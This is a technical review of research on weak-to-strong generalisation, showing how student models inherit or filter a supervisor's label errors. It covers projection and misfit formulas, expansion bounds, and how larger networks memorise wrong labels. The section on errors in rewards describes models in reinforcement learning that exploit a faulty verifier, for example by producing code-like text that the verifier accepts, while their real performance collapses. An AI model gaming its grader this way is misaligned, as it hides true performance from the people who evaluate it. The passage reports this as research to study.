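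Their next test used the original language tasks and six sets of labels. All six had the supervisor's error rate, but the wrong labels fell on different questions:

- the questions the supervisor really got wrong
- randomly chosen questions
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the questions that the ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence

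PGR varied widely between these sets, even though the weak labels were equally accurate. With the supervisor's real mistakes, students often generalised well at first and then began to learn the errors. They learned the errors much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest questions. A model can easily detect length, so the student only has to learn to reverse its answer on long questions. With random errors, generalisation often kept improving throughout training.

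In the last test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer as an opinion and asked the student what it thought. This made the supervisor's mistakes completely predictable from the input and trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 with the original prompts to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the student still improved somewhat on the supervisor in a few tasks.

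These tests show that students can lose nearly all of their advantage when the supervisor is easy to imitate, but not how easy a real supervisor would be to imitate. The probes and the added sentence are deliberately extreme, and Burns and colleagues warn that random errors, which students handle well, are very different from the errors people make.

### Medical images with equal error rates

Xu and colleagues compared a real model's errors with random ones on three sets of medical images. Their supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model that labels an image by measuring how well it matches written descriptions. The students were much smaller image classifiers. BiomedCLIP has about 400 million parameters, while the main student for the tissue images had 8 million. Unlike in the usual weak-to-strong setup, the supervisor was larger than its students, but it had no training on these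 tasks, and students with enough correct labels easily outperformed it.

For each dataset, Xu and colleagues created a second set of weak labels by randomly flipping correct labels at BiomedCLIP's error rate. They scored students by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The table shows the results for students that also had 100 correct labels.

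| Images | Task | Error rate | Weak labels | AUC with BiomedCLIP's labels | AUC with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue (PCAM) | Cancer or no cancer | 27.2% | 50,000 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | One of eight diagnoses | 20.5% | 5,000 | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| Chest X-rays (NIH) | 15 yes-or-no labels | 28.3% | 5,000 | 0.619 | 0.575 |

The tissue images give the cleanest comparison because the task has only two answers and is the same for BiomedCLIP and the student. With BiomedCLIP's labels, the student's AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.85, close to BiomedCLIP's own 0.84, whether it had 10 correct labels or 1,000. With randomly flipped labels, the student's AUC reached between 0.94 and 0.96.

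Even so, the student didn't average out the random errors as efficiently as the theory predicts. By Xu and colleagues' exchange rate, 50,000 labels with 27.2% of them flipped should be worth about 7,800 correct ones. A student trained on only 5,000 correct labels did slightly better than the one trained on the flipped labels, with an AUC of 0.970.

Adding BiomedCLIP's labels, which contain systematic errors, to those 5,000 correct labels pulled the student towards the supervisor. The student's AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.954 with 1,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels, to 0.937 with 5,000 and to 0.874 with 50,000. The same weak labels helped when correct labels were scarce. Adding 50,000 of them to only 10 correct labels raised the student's AUC from 0.579 to 0.846. They stopped helping once the student had about 100 correct labels, which were enough for it to outperform BiomedCLIP without them.

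The gap is larger for skin lesions, but it comes from missing detail in the labels as well as systematic errors. Xu and colleagues asked BiomedCLIP only whether a lesion was malignant or benign, and used the answer to label all eight diagnoses. These labels can't teach a student to distinguish one malignant diagnosis from another. The randomly flipped labels started from the correct diagnosis, so most of them kept this detail.

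The result was reversed on the chest X-rays, mainly because most of the conditions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a particular condition. Flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 36 correct positive labels and creates about 269 false ones, so only 12% of the positive labels are right. In principle a student can still average out the errors, because X-rays with the condition get a positive label more often than the others. But 5,000 labels are too few for the student to do this well for rare conditions.

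BiomedCLIP's answers were coarse here too, because it classified each X-ray only as normal or abnormal, and Xu and colleagues applied that result to all 15 labels. An abnormal X-ray is more likely to show almost any of the conditions, so the result was informative about most of them. For fluid in the lungs (edema), for example, students with 100 correct labels reached an AUC of 0.799 with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.592 with random flips.

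A serious systematic error is not visible in the average. It affects "No Finding", one of the 15 labels, which applies to more than half of the X-rays. The same judgement that an X-ray was abnormal counted as a positive answer for this label, as it did for the others, when it should have counted as a negative one. Students trained mostly on these labels had an AUC of 0.284 for "No Finding", far worse than guessing.

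The advantage of BiomedCLIP's labels over randomly flipped ones on the X-rays probably depends on the limited number of labels. With 50 correct labels, increasing the number of weak labels from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the student's average AUC only from 0.622 to 0.623. In theory, students trained on randomly flipped labels should keep improving with more labels and eventually do better, but Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on X-rays only at 5,000 weak labels.

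### Errors by people and language models

Language models that label text also make systematic errors. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2025) used Llama-3-70b to label sentences by the relationship between two things each sentence mentions. About half of the labels were wrong. The errors were concentrated on related classes, whereas uniform noise would have spread them evenly over the other classes. Two other language models made similar errors, so combining labels from several models might not remove them.

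In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared how random errors and errors that depend on the example affect classifiers that detect when a language model's answer isn't supported by its source text. Errors that depended on the example significantly harmed detection, unlike random ones. The paper also cites a 2022 study which found that BERT, an older language model, was robust to random noise but vulnerable to the errors of automatic labelling rules.

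The difference also shows up in how often classifiers repeat wrong labels. *AlleNoise* (2024) compared real labelling errors with several kinds of artificial noise in a large text-classification dataset. On mislabelled validation examples, classifiers almost never repeated the wrong label if the noise was uniform or always replaced a class with the same other class. They repeated it 2 to 8% of the time with two more complex kinds of artificial noise, and considerably more often with the real errors.

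These comparisons do not show whether real errors are harmful because they favour certain classes or because they depend on the individual input. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) separated these explanations by comparing human errors on small photographs with artificial errors that confused the same pairs of classes at the same rates. Models often failed to learn the artificial wrong labels at all. They learned the human errors more easily because those errors tended to occur on images that resembled the wrong class, such as deer that looked like horses.

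Other studies compare language-model labels with correct ones, without a control with random errors. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) trained small models to find names of people, places, chemicals and other entities in text. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of entities a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

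| Dataset | Labelling model | Student trained on its labels | Student trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The students scored within about three points of the model that labelled their data and well below what they could achieve with correct labels. On three of the four datasets they did worse than the labelling model. We would expect these results if systematic errors in the labels limited the students' scores, though similar scores don't prove that the students made the same mistakes as the labelling model.

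More data doesn't seem to remove this limit. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), as the amount of data grew, classifiers trained on language-model labels stopped improving earlier than those trained on correct labels. The paper attributes this to systematic errors in the labels. Both the labelling model and the classifiers did poorly on rare classes, although models trained on correct labels often do too.

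### Errors in rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and a verifier, such as a program that checks them, rewards the ones it accepts. If the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, they weaken the training signal by the same factor as class-dependent label noise. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the signal shrinks to 1 − a − b times its original size, where a is now the share of correct answers the verifier rejects and b is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

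Systematic errors can do more damage when a verifier grades the model's answers than in ordinary training on labels, because the model can learn to give more of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on decimal arithmetic with a deliberately faulty verifier. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only slowed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format.

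Systematically accepting wrong answers was much more harmful. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model's real performance plateaued at a suboptimal level. When the word was "python", performance fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In another version, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one. By about training step 50, it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers.

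Random errors are less harmful than systematic ones only if enough correct labels remain. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on mathematics problems whose reference answers were all wrong. When the wrong answers came from a language model, accuracy was 8 to 10% lower than with correct answers. When they were random numbers, accuracy fell below its level before training. Averaging could not recover the correct answers because the data contained none.

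Zhu and Kang also measured the effect of real human errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

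## Which part of the supervisor's error a student can inherit

The student cannot inherit some of the supervisor's systematic errors, because no setting of its weights can reproduce them. For models that predict a number and train on squared error, an exact formula based on this idea splits the supervisor's error into a part that the student inherits and a part that it filters out.

### The projection formula

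Suppose the task is to score product reviews for customer satisfaction. Let f(x) be the correct score for review x. The supervisor gives the score f(x) + e(x), where e(x) is its error. A model's risk is its mean squared error against the correct scores, so the supervisor's risk is the average of e(x)² over all reviews, usually written ‖e‖².

The student has a fixed set of features, such as the internal representations of a pretrained model, and training only chooses a weight for each one. It can represent any weighted sum of its features and nothing else. With unlimited weak labels, training on squared error finds the representable function that is closest to the supervisor's scores. Geometrically this is a projection, like the shadow that a stick casts on the floor when the light is directly overhead. If P stands for the projection, then:

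student's scores = P(f + e) = Pf + Pe

student's error = Pe − (f − Pf)

Pe is itself a representable function, so it lies flat on the floor. The other piece, f − Pf, is the part of the target that the student can't represent, and it stands perpendicular to the floor. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of perpendicular pieces add up:

student's risk = ‖f − Pf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

The first term is the missed target, which equals the risk of the ceiling model because a student trained on correct scores would learn Pf. The second term is the inherited error, which in this setting is the entire difference between the student's risk and the ceiling model's.

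The supervisor's risk divides in the same way, into the inherited part ‖Pe‖² and a filtered part ‖e − Pe‖². Subtracting the student's risk from it gives the student's gain over the supervisor:

gain = ‖e − Pe‖² − ‖f − Pf‖²

The student beats its supervisor if the error it filters out is larger than the part of the target it misses. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) build on this formula to work out which supervisors a given student should learn from.

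The formula may also explain why OpenAI's student probes barely improved on their supervisors. The probes could represent the supervisors' answers exactly, so projecting those answers would change nothing. The formula fits the probes only loosely because they were classifiers, but the same reasoning applies.

### When disagreement equals improvement

If the student can represent the target, then f − Pf is zero and the gain is simply the filtered error, ‖e − Pe‖². The student's scores then differ from the supervisor's by exactly e − Pe, so their mean squared disagreement is the same quantity:

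gain = disagreement between student and supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the disagreement between the student and its supervisor the misfit. They proved that the student's gain over the supervisor is at least as large as the misfit. For this result, the functions the student can represent only have to form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also representable.

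Their proof is geometric. The student's function is the closest one to the supervisor's scores in the whole set. Since the target is also in the set, so is every point on the straight line from the student's function to the target. A first step along that line can't bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the angle between the line to the target and the line to the supervisor must be at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two:

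supervisor's risk ≥ student's risk + misfit

For example, if the supervisor's risk is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's risk is at most 1. The misfit is also the student's final training loss on the weak labels. Under these assumptions, a higher final loss means a larger guaranteed improvement over the supervisor, and a student that fits the weak labels perfectly is no better than the supervisor.

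Charikar and colleagues tested the relationship on 100 artificial prediction tasks. The supervisor's features came from a two-layer network and the student's from an eight-layer one. They trained only the final linear layer of each model on the tasks. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit.

In the next experiment, the models predicted physical properties of real molecules. The student used features from MolBERT, a transformer pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were much smaller transformers. On one dataset, which measures how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the students' errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24, and the gain fell short of the misfit by between 0.04 and 0.17. A second version of the theorem allows for such shortfalls by adding error terms for a target that the student can only approximate and for a limited number of weak labels.

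These results suggest choosing the supervisor whose error minus misfit is lowest. On the same dataset, this rule picked the supervisor whose student performed best. The rule still requires some ground truth to measure each supervisor's error.

A student's disagreement with its supervisor indicates improvement only if the student can represent the target well. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two networks, so that the supervisor had the better features, the disagreement matched the student's loss of accuracy instead. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The eight-layer network then learned worse features than the two-layer one, and as a student it lost accuracy by about the amount of the disagreement. They conclude that which model counts as the strong one should depend on the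 quality of its representation, and not only on its size.

### Supervisors with equal errors and students with unequal ones

Li and Cai give an example with two directions, one that the student can represent and one that it can't. In a version with review scores, the student's features record whether a review mentions the price but not whether it is long. Half of all reviews are long, half mention the price, and the two properties are independent. The correct score depends partly on length, and the student's missed target is 2.

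The example compares two pairs of supervisors. In the first pair, the larger error concerns length, and in the second pair it concerns price.

| Pair | Supervisor's error depends on | Supervisor's risk | Inherited error | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Length | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| First | Price | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| First | *Average* | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | Price | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Second | Length | 2 | 0 | 2 |
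| Second | *Average* | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The supervisors in both pairs have an average risk of 5, but their students average 3 in one pair and 6 in the other. In the first pair, the supervisor with four times the error produces the better student, because the student filters out all of that supervisor's error and none of the other's.

More generally, Li and Cai proved that the supervisor's risk and the missed target determine only a range for the student's risk. The range runs from the missed target alone, if the student inherits nothing, to the missed target plus all of the supervisor's risk. In one of their simulated collections of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions, but fell to 0.34 when the errors had more structure. Li and Cai leave open how often this happens with real supervisors.

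The formula also describes a trade-off in larger students. Giving a student an extra feature can only shrink the missed target, because the student can now represent more functions, and for the same reason it can only increase the inherited error. If the new feature is uncorrelated with the existing ones, the change in the student's risk is:

change in risk = (error along the new feature)² − (target along the new feature)²

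The new feature helps if the correct scores depend on it more strongly than the supervisor's error does. Suppose the student in the example gains a feature for length. It can now represent everything, so it reproduces its supervisor exactly. Its average risk rises from 3 to 5 with the first pair and falls from 6 to 5 with the second.

In both cases the student inherits an average error of 5, up from 1 or 4. A larger student can therefore copy more of its supervisor's error, which raises its error-copying rate, even as it becomes more accurate.

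This trade-off assumes that the larger student keeps all the smaller one's features and adds more. Larger pretrained models may instead have different features, which capture the target better but the supervisor's errors no better. Then the part of the target the student misses and the error it inherits could both shrink, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether copying increases with size.

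### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

A developer without ground truth can still see the inputs, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers. Li and Cai show that this isn't enough to tell whether the student has improved on its supervisor.

In their example, each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. The supervisor's score is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The correct score is one of two functions, and everything the developer sees is the same in either case.

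| | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Supervisor's error | 1½u + z | 2½u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's risk | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Missed target | 1 | 1 |
| Inherited error | 3.25 | 7.25 |
| Student's risk | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | +3 |

The student drops v in both cases. This loses useful information if the supervisor was right about v, and corrects a mistake if the supervisor was wrong. Without correct labels, no procedure can guarantee a better than even chance of guessing which has happened, however many unlabelled inputs it uses.

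Li and Cai's general formula shows what is missing:

gain = misfit − 2 × average of [correct score × (supervisor's score − student's score)]

The misfit can be measured without ground truth, and here it equals 1. The second term depends on the correct scores, and it is −2 in the first case and +2 in the second. If the student can represent the target, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier identity, but the developer can't confirm this from the weak labels.

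Only this one average is missing for each supervisor, so a modest number of correct labels is enough to estimate it. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, because small gains are harder to distinguish from losses. Li and Cai simulated how many correct labels were needed for a 90% chance of getting the sign of the gain right for every supervisor in a collection. About 100 were enough for any number of supervisors that all depended on the same missing average. When each supervisor depended on a different average, two supervisors required 175 labels and 256 supervisors required 749.

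### Mistakes among similar, correctly labelled inputs

A related condition covers classification, where the supervisor chooses from a fixed set of answers. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from a very crude supervisor for film reviews. It labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and reviews containing "horrible" as negative, and gives no label to reviews containing neither word.

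This supervisor wrongly labels "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive but correctly labels "a horrible waste of two hours" as negative. Suppose the training data contains three such correctly labelled variants of the mislabelled review, and the student's features reflect meaning, so it gives all four reviews the same label. Labelling them positive would contradict three of the weak labels, while labelling them negative would contradict only one. Training to fit the weak labels therefore leads this student to correct the mistake.

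A student that sees only which words a review contains can match all four labels by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible", and no weight on any other word. It then reproduces the supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, and can only guess when neither word appears.

Lang and colleagues use a condition called expansion. Roughly, it requires the mislabelled inputs to have many correctly labelled neighbours, which are inputs close to them, such as paraphrases. A constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. For any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled inputs that the student could answer correctly, the share of mislabelled inputs that neighbour the group must be at least c times the group's share of the correctly labelled inputs. If c is 0.8, a group with half of the correctly labelled inputs must have neighbours among at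 least 40% of the mislabelled ones.

Let α be the supervisor's error rate within one class. For a student that fits the weak labels reasonably well and always gives neighbours the same answer, Lang and colleagues prove that:

student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

When c is zero, the bound means only that the student's error can't exceed its disagreement with the supervisor plus the supervisor's error, which is true of any student. Expansion (c above zero) tightens the bound. A student that corrected every mistake and changed nothing else would disagree with the weak labels at the supervisor's error rate, α, so the bound would be α × (2 − 1.5c). This is below α only if c is above two thirds. A more general version of the bound allows the student to treat some neighbours differently, as real models do.

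Lang and colleagues tested the idea on IMDb film reviews, using a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences. They used language models to generate paraphrases as neighbours. The table covers reviews that received a weak label and gives each student measure's highest value across five training runs.

| Reviews | Supervisor's error | Measured c | Student's disagreement with supervisor | Student's error |
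|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 35% |

The student corrected most of its supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was strong, but did slightly worse than its supervisor on positive reviews, where expansion was weaker. It contradicted the keyword rule on up to 29% of the positive reviews, so it wasn't simply imitating the rule, but the figures imply that it introduced roughly as many mistakes as it corrected.

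This matches the theory, but a comparison between two classes in one dataset is weak evidence. Computing c exactly is also intractable, so Lang and colleagues approximated it by training on different samples and taking the lowest value they found. The true value may be lower.

Expansion is least likely to help when a mistake covers a whole region of similar inputs. For example, the supervisor that ignores negation mislabels both "no complaints here" and its neighbour "not bad at all". Expansion can help the student correct them only if the student's features also place them near differently worded praise that the supervisor labels correctly, such as "works perfectly".

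### Bias and variance in the supervisor's error

Researchers can also divide the supervisor's error by its origin, into bias and variance. If they trained many supervisors of the same kind on different samples, nearly all of them would share some errors, which are the bias. Other errors would differ from one supervisor to the next because each had picked up accidents of its own training sample, and these are the variance.

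Variance differs from random label error in that a student with enough labels could learn a particular supervisor's accidental errors. The student can often avoid most of these errors, though, because they tend to be spread thinly across all the features the supervisor has fitted, while the target may depend mainly on the most prominent features. A student restricted to those features would then keep most of the target and drop much of the variance.

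Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, analyse this for a simple kind of network. Its first layer produces fixed random features, and training adjusts only the weights on them, with a penalty on large weights. They study how quickly each model's error falls as the supervisor receives more ground-truth examples. This relationship is called a scaling law, and the error is roughly proportional to n^(−γ), where n is the number of examples. A student improves the scaling law if its γ is larger than the supervisor's, so that its advantage keeps growing with n.

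In this analysis, variance includes only the error that comes from noise in the supervisor's own training labels. All other error counts as bias, including error from the limits of the supervisor's random features.

| Supervisor | Can the student improve the scaling law? |
|---|---|
| Error mostly variance | Always, with suitable settings |
| Error mostly bias | Only in some settings, and only if the student has more features than the supervisor |
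| Optimally tuned | Never |

The improvement can be very large in the first case. A supervisor with too weak a penalty on its weights can fit so much noise that its error doesn't fall as it gets more data. A well-tuned student's error can still fall at the best rate any method could achieve, provided the target isn't too smooth. Wu and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 20,000 dimensions, where the supervisor's error stayed flat while the student's fell at the optimal rate.

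A student that removes variance succeeds by using fewer effective features, and with unlimited weak labels it must have a smaller network than its supervisor. So it isn't stronger than the supervisor in the usual sense, and a supervisor with better settings could have achieved the same rate by itself.

Bias is harder to remove because the student needs a sufficiently smooth target and the right number of weak labels, as well as more features. Wu and colleagues found that reducing bias did not improve the scaling law when the supply of labels was unlimited. This broadly agrees with the limit Yao and colleagues found.

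Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study a supervisor whose only weakness is its small number of random features. The supervisor trains on unlimited noise-free data, so all of its error is bias by Wu and colleagues' definition. The student has infinitely many features and, if trained to convergence, reproduces the supervisor exactly, as the projection formula predicts for a student that can represent everything.

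If training stops at the right moment, however, the student's error can be roughly the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, for example, the student's could be around 0.01, apart from a constant factor. Oliveira and Paquette also show that no stopping time can do better than the square.

Oliveira and Paquette divide the error differently from Wu and colleagues. A supervisor of the same size with a different draw of random features would make somewhat different mistakes, and Oliveira and Paquette count this variation as variance even though it doesn't come from noisy labels. In their analysis, the student's bias falls during training and its variance rises, so stopping training partway can avoid much of both. Wu and colleagues limit the student with a penalty on its weights and don't analyse early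 stopping.

The squared improvement holds for targets of a single level of complexity. If a target mixes simple and complex parts, the parts may need different stopping times, and the improvement can be smaller. The results for ReLU networks also depend on the unproved assumption that their random features behave like Gaussian ones. The simulations closely match the formulas.

### Where fine-tuned language models depart from the theory

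The projection formula requires a linear learner, meaning that training on the sum of two sets of labels gives the sum of the students trained on each set. A linear layer on top of a frozen pretrained model meets this condition. So does a student with a penalty on its weights or a fixed stopping time, but its risk has an extra term. Students trained in either of these ways tend to underestimate the target, and the supervisor's errors can partly offset this. The number of labels can also restrict a student. In the linear models that Zeinalpour and Najafi analyse, a student with m weak labels can learn only functions within an m-dimensional space.

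Ordinary fine-tuning changes the features, so the learner is no longer linear. The functions the student can represent are then not fixed in advance, and it could learn a new feature that matches its supervisor's error. Li and Cai acknowledge this as a limitation of their results. Even choosing the training settings separately for each set of labels breaks linearity.

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend linear models as an approximation on the grounds that very wide networks behave like linear models with fixed features during training, and that Malladi and colleagues (2023) found a similar description approximately fits the fine-tuning of language models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues analyze students that see each weak label once, and divide the student's error into three parts: a mismatch between the two models' features, noise passed on by the supervisor,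 and error from the student's unfinished training. The projection formula has no term for the third because it assumes that training has found the best fit.

The formula also depends on squared error, but language models are usually trained on cross-entropy and scored by accuracy. An inherited error in a review's score changes its classification only if it pushes the score across the boundary between positive and negative. A small inherited error on borderline reviews could therefore cause more misclassifications than a large one on clear-cut reviews.

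The main difficulty with a large language model whose weights are all trained is that it can probably represent almost any error function its supervisor might have. The formula would then predict that the student imitates the supervisor completely, as Burns and colleagues expected with infinite data. With limited training, the result depends on which functions the student learns first.

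## Why larger networks memorise wrong labels faster

### Fitting random labels

Neural networks can fit labels that follow no pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained standard image classifiers on the result. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.8% on new images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With the correct labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but it scored 86% on new images.

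Random labels increased training time only by a small constant factor, and Zhang and colleagues didn't have to adjust any settings. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a bigger Inception network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. It still fitted about 90% with regularisation (measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights). But AlexNet, an older network, failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels with the weight penalty on.

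Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples, each described by d numbers. For 10,000 examples of 1,000 numbers each, 21,000 parameters are enough. The language models in weak-to-strong experiments have far more parameters.

Among large networks, size may matter more for how quickly they fit wrong labels than for whether they can. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) attributes students' overfitting to the "strong fit ability" of strong models, but a student a tenth of the size would usually have enough parameters to fit every weak label too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the networks that fit random labels almost perfectly also generalise well on natural data, so they can't generalise because they are limited to a simple class of functions.

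### Larger language models need fewer passes

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, measured how quickly language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters memorise their training text. They trained the models on WikiText-103, which has about 103 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and counted how many passes over the text each model needed before its top guess for the next token was right a given share of the time.

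Larger models needed fewer passes to reach 90%. Model size made almost no difference at 40%, because models of every size reached it within the first few passes. The advantage of larger models grew as the threshold rose towards 95%.

Masked language models, which fill in blanks instead of continuing a text, were a partial exception. Smaller ones memorised faster at first, but larger ones overtook them somewhere between 60% and 70% memorisation. Tirumala and colleagues also used a corpus of 39 billion tokens, which was too large for repeated passes, so they counted training updates instead. On that corpus, larger models of both kinds memorised faster.

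Differences in learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, didn't fully explain the result, because larger models still reached 90% memorisation sooner when all sizes used the same rate. Overfitting didn't explain it either, since larger models memorised more of the training text before their predictions on held-out text began to get worse. Tirumala and colleagues left the cause open.

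Their measure is accuracy on the training text, so it includes tokens a model could have predicted without seeing that passage. Larger models are better at predicting unseen text, which probably accounts for part of their speed. Feldman's definition would count only the difference that training on the passage makes. Random wrong labels give a cleaner test, because nothing else in the data helps a model predict them.

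### Why some labels take longer to fit

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, explain training speed with a simplified network. They assume that each weight stays close to its starting value, so that a small change in the weight has a proportional effect on the output:

output ≈ starting output + sum over all weights of (change in weight × sensitivity of the output to that weight)

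The sensitivities keep their starting values. This makes the network a linear model, with the sensitivities as its features.

An update that fits one training example also changes the outputs for other examples, especially those with similar sensitivities. The tangent kernel, K, is a table of these similarities for every pair of training examples. If the network trains on squared error with learning rate η, then:

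errors after time t = exp(−ηKt) × starting errors

Because K is a table, the exponential mixes the errors of different examples. It becomes simpler if we divide the errors into the eigenvectors of K, which are patterns of error that training shrinks without changing their shape. Along each of these directions:

error after time t = starting error × exp(−rate × t)

The rate is η times the corresponding eigenvalue. It is high for patterns that many similar examples share and low for patterns that distinguish similar examples from each other.

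Suppose a network trains on ten positive reviews, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.9 to each of the others. The supervisor correctly labels nine of them as positive (+1) and mislabels one as negative (−1). All the outputs start at zero, and η is 1.

The part of the error that all ten reviews share shrinks at a rate of 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, because an update for one review also helps with the others. Differences between the reviews shrink at a rate of only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The labels average 0.8, so all ten outputs first rise towards 0.8, and the mislabelled review then slowly separates from the rest:

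output for the mislabelled review = 0.8 × (1 − exp(−9.1t)) − 1.8 × (1 − exp(−0.1t))

At t = 0.5 the output is about 0.70, so the network classifies the review correctly despite its label. The output falls below zero at about t = 5.9 and then approaches −1, the wrong label.

If the supervisor had labelled all ten reviews as negative, the network would have learned the mistake at the fast rate of 9.1. A network can therefore learn a systematic error across many similar inputs as quickly as it learns correct answers.

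*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) found the same distinction in real images. The experiments used two classes at a time from CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The correct labels lay mostly along the fast directions, while random labels also had components along slow ones. This explains why networks take longer to fit random labels.

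The formula also suggests that a network memorises labels faster when its inputs are easier to tell apart. If the similarity between the ten reviews were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the slow rate would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that networks began to fit random labels sooner when the images were random pixels, and suggested a similar explanation. When Tirumala and colleagues put a unique number in front of each training passage, their smallest model memorised the text faster.

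### What extra width changes

The width of a network is the number of neurons in each layer. If a network has fewer parameters than training examples, some directions have a rate of zero, so training never reduces the error along them. A wider network can have a positive rate in every direction, so it can eventually fit every label.

Extra width can also increase the rates. Each entry in K is a sum over all the weights, and in a conventional network this sum grows roughly in proportion to width. At the same learning rate, a network twice as wide therefore fits every direction about twice as fast. In a fixed training time, it gets further in fitting the slow directions, where the individual wrong labels are.

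This speed-up depends on the learning rate. Wide networks become unstable at learning rates that work for narrow ones, and reducing the rate in proportion to width cancels the advantage. Lee and colleagues build this adjustment into their networks, and the speeds at which the networks learn then settle at fixed values as width increases. The formula therefore predicts an advantage for larger models when all sizes use the same learning rate, as in Tirumala and colleagues' check, but not necessarily when each size uses its own best rate.

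In this account, greater width speeds up learning along the fast and slow directions by the same factor, so a wide network still learns what similar examples have in common before it memorises the exceptions.

The account is exact only for infinitely wide networks with a small enough learning rate. The exponential formula also requires squared error, although the linear approximation works with other losses. In experiments, Lee and colleagues found that this approximation closely matched networks of practical size, and that the tangent kernel changed less during training in wider networks. They also cite Chizat and colleagues' objection that networks that the approximation describes well may be too simple to represent realistic ones.

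Ordinary fine-tuning changes a network's features, and so changes which examples it represents as similar. An error that the network learns slowly at first can therefore become faster to learn as training continues.

### Two arithmetic studies that found opposite orders

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026), networks learned the wrong labels first. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. They used half of all possible problems for training and replaced some of the answers with random wrong ones. The networks ranged in width from 17 to 4,097 hidden neurons.

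Larger networks fitted both the correct and the wrong training labels faster. Early in training, accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones, and the lead was larger when fewer labels were wrong. This happened with several training algorithms. The networks learned the actual rule much later. Their accuracy on new problems improved well after they had fitted the training set, a delay researchers call grokking.

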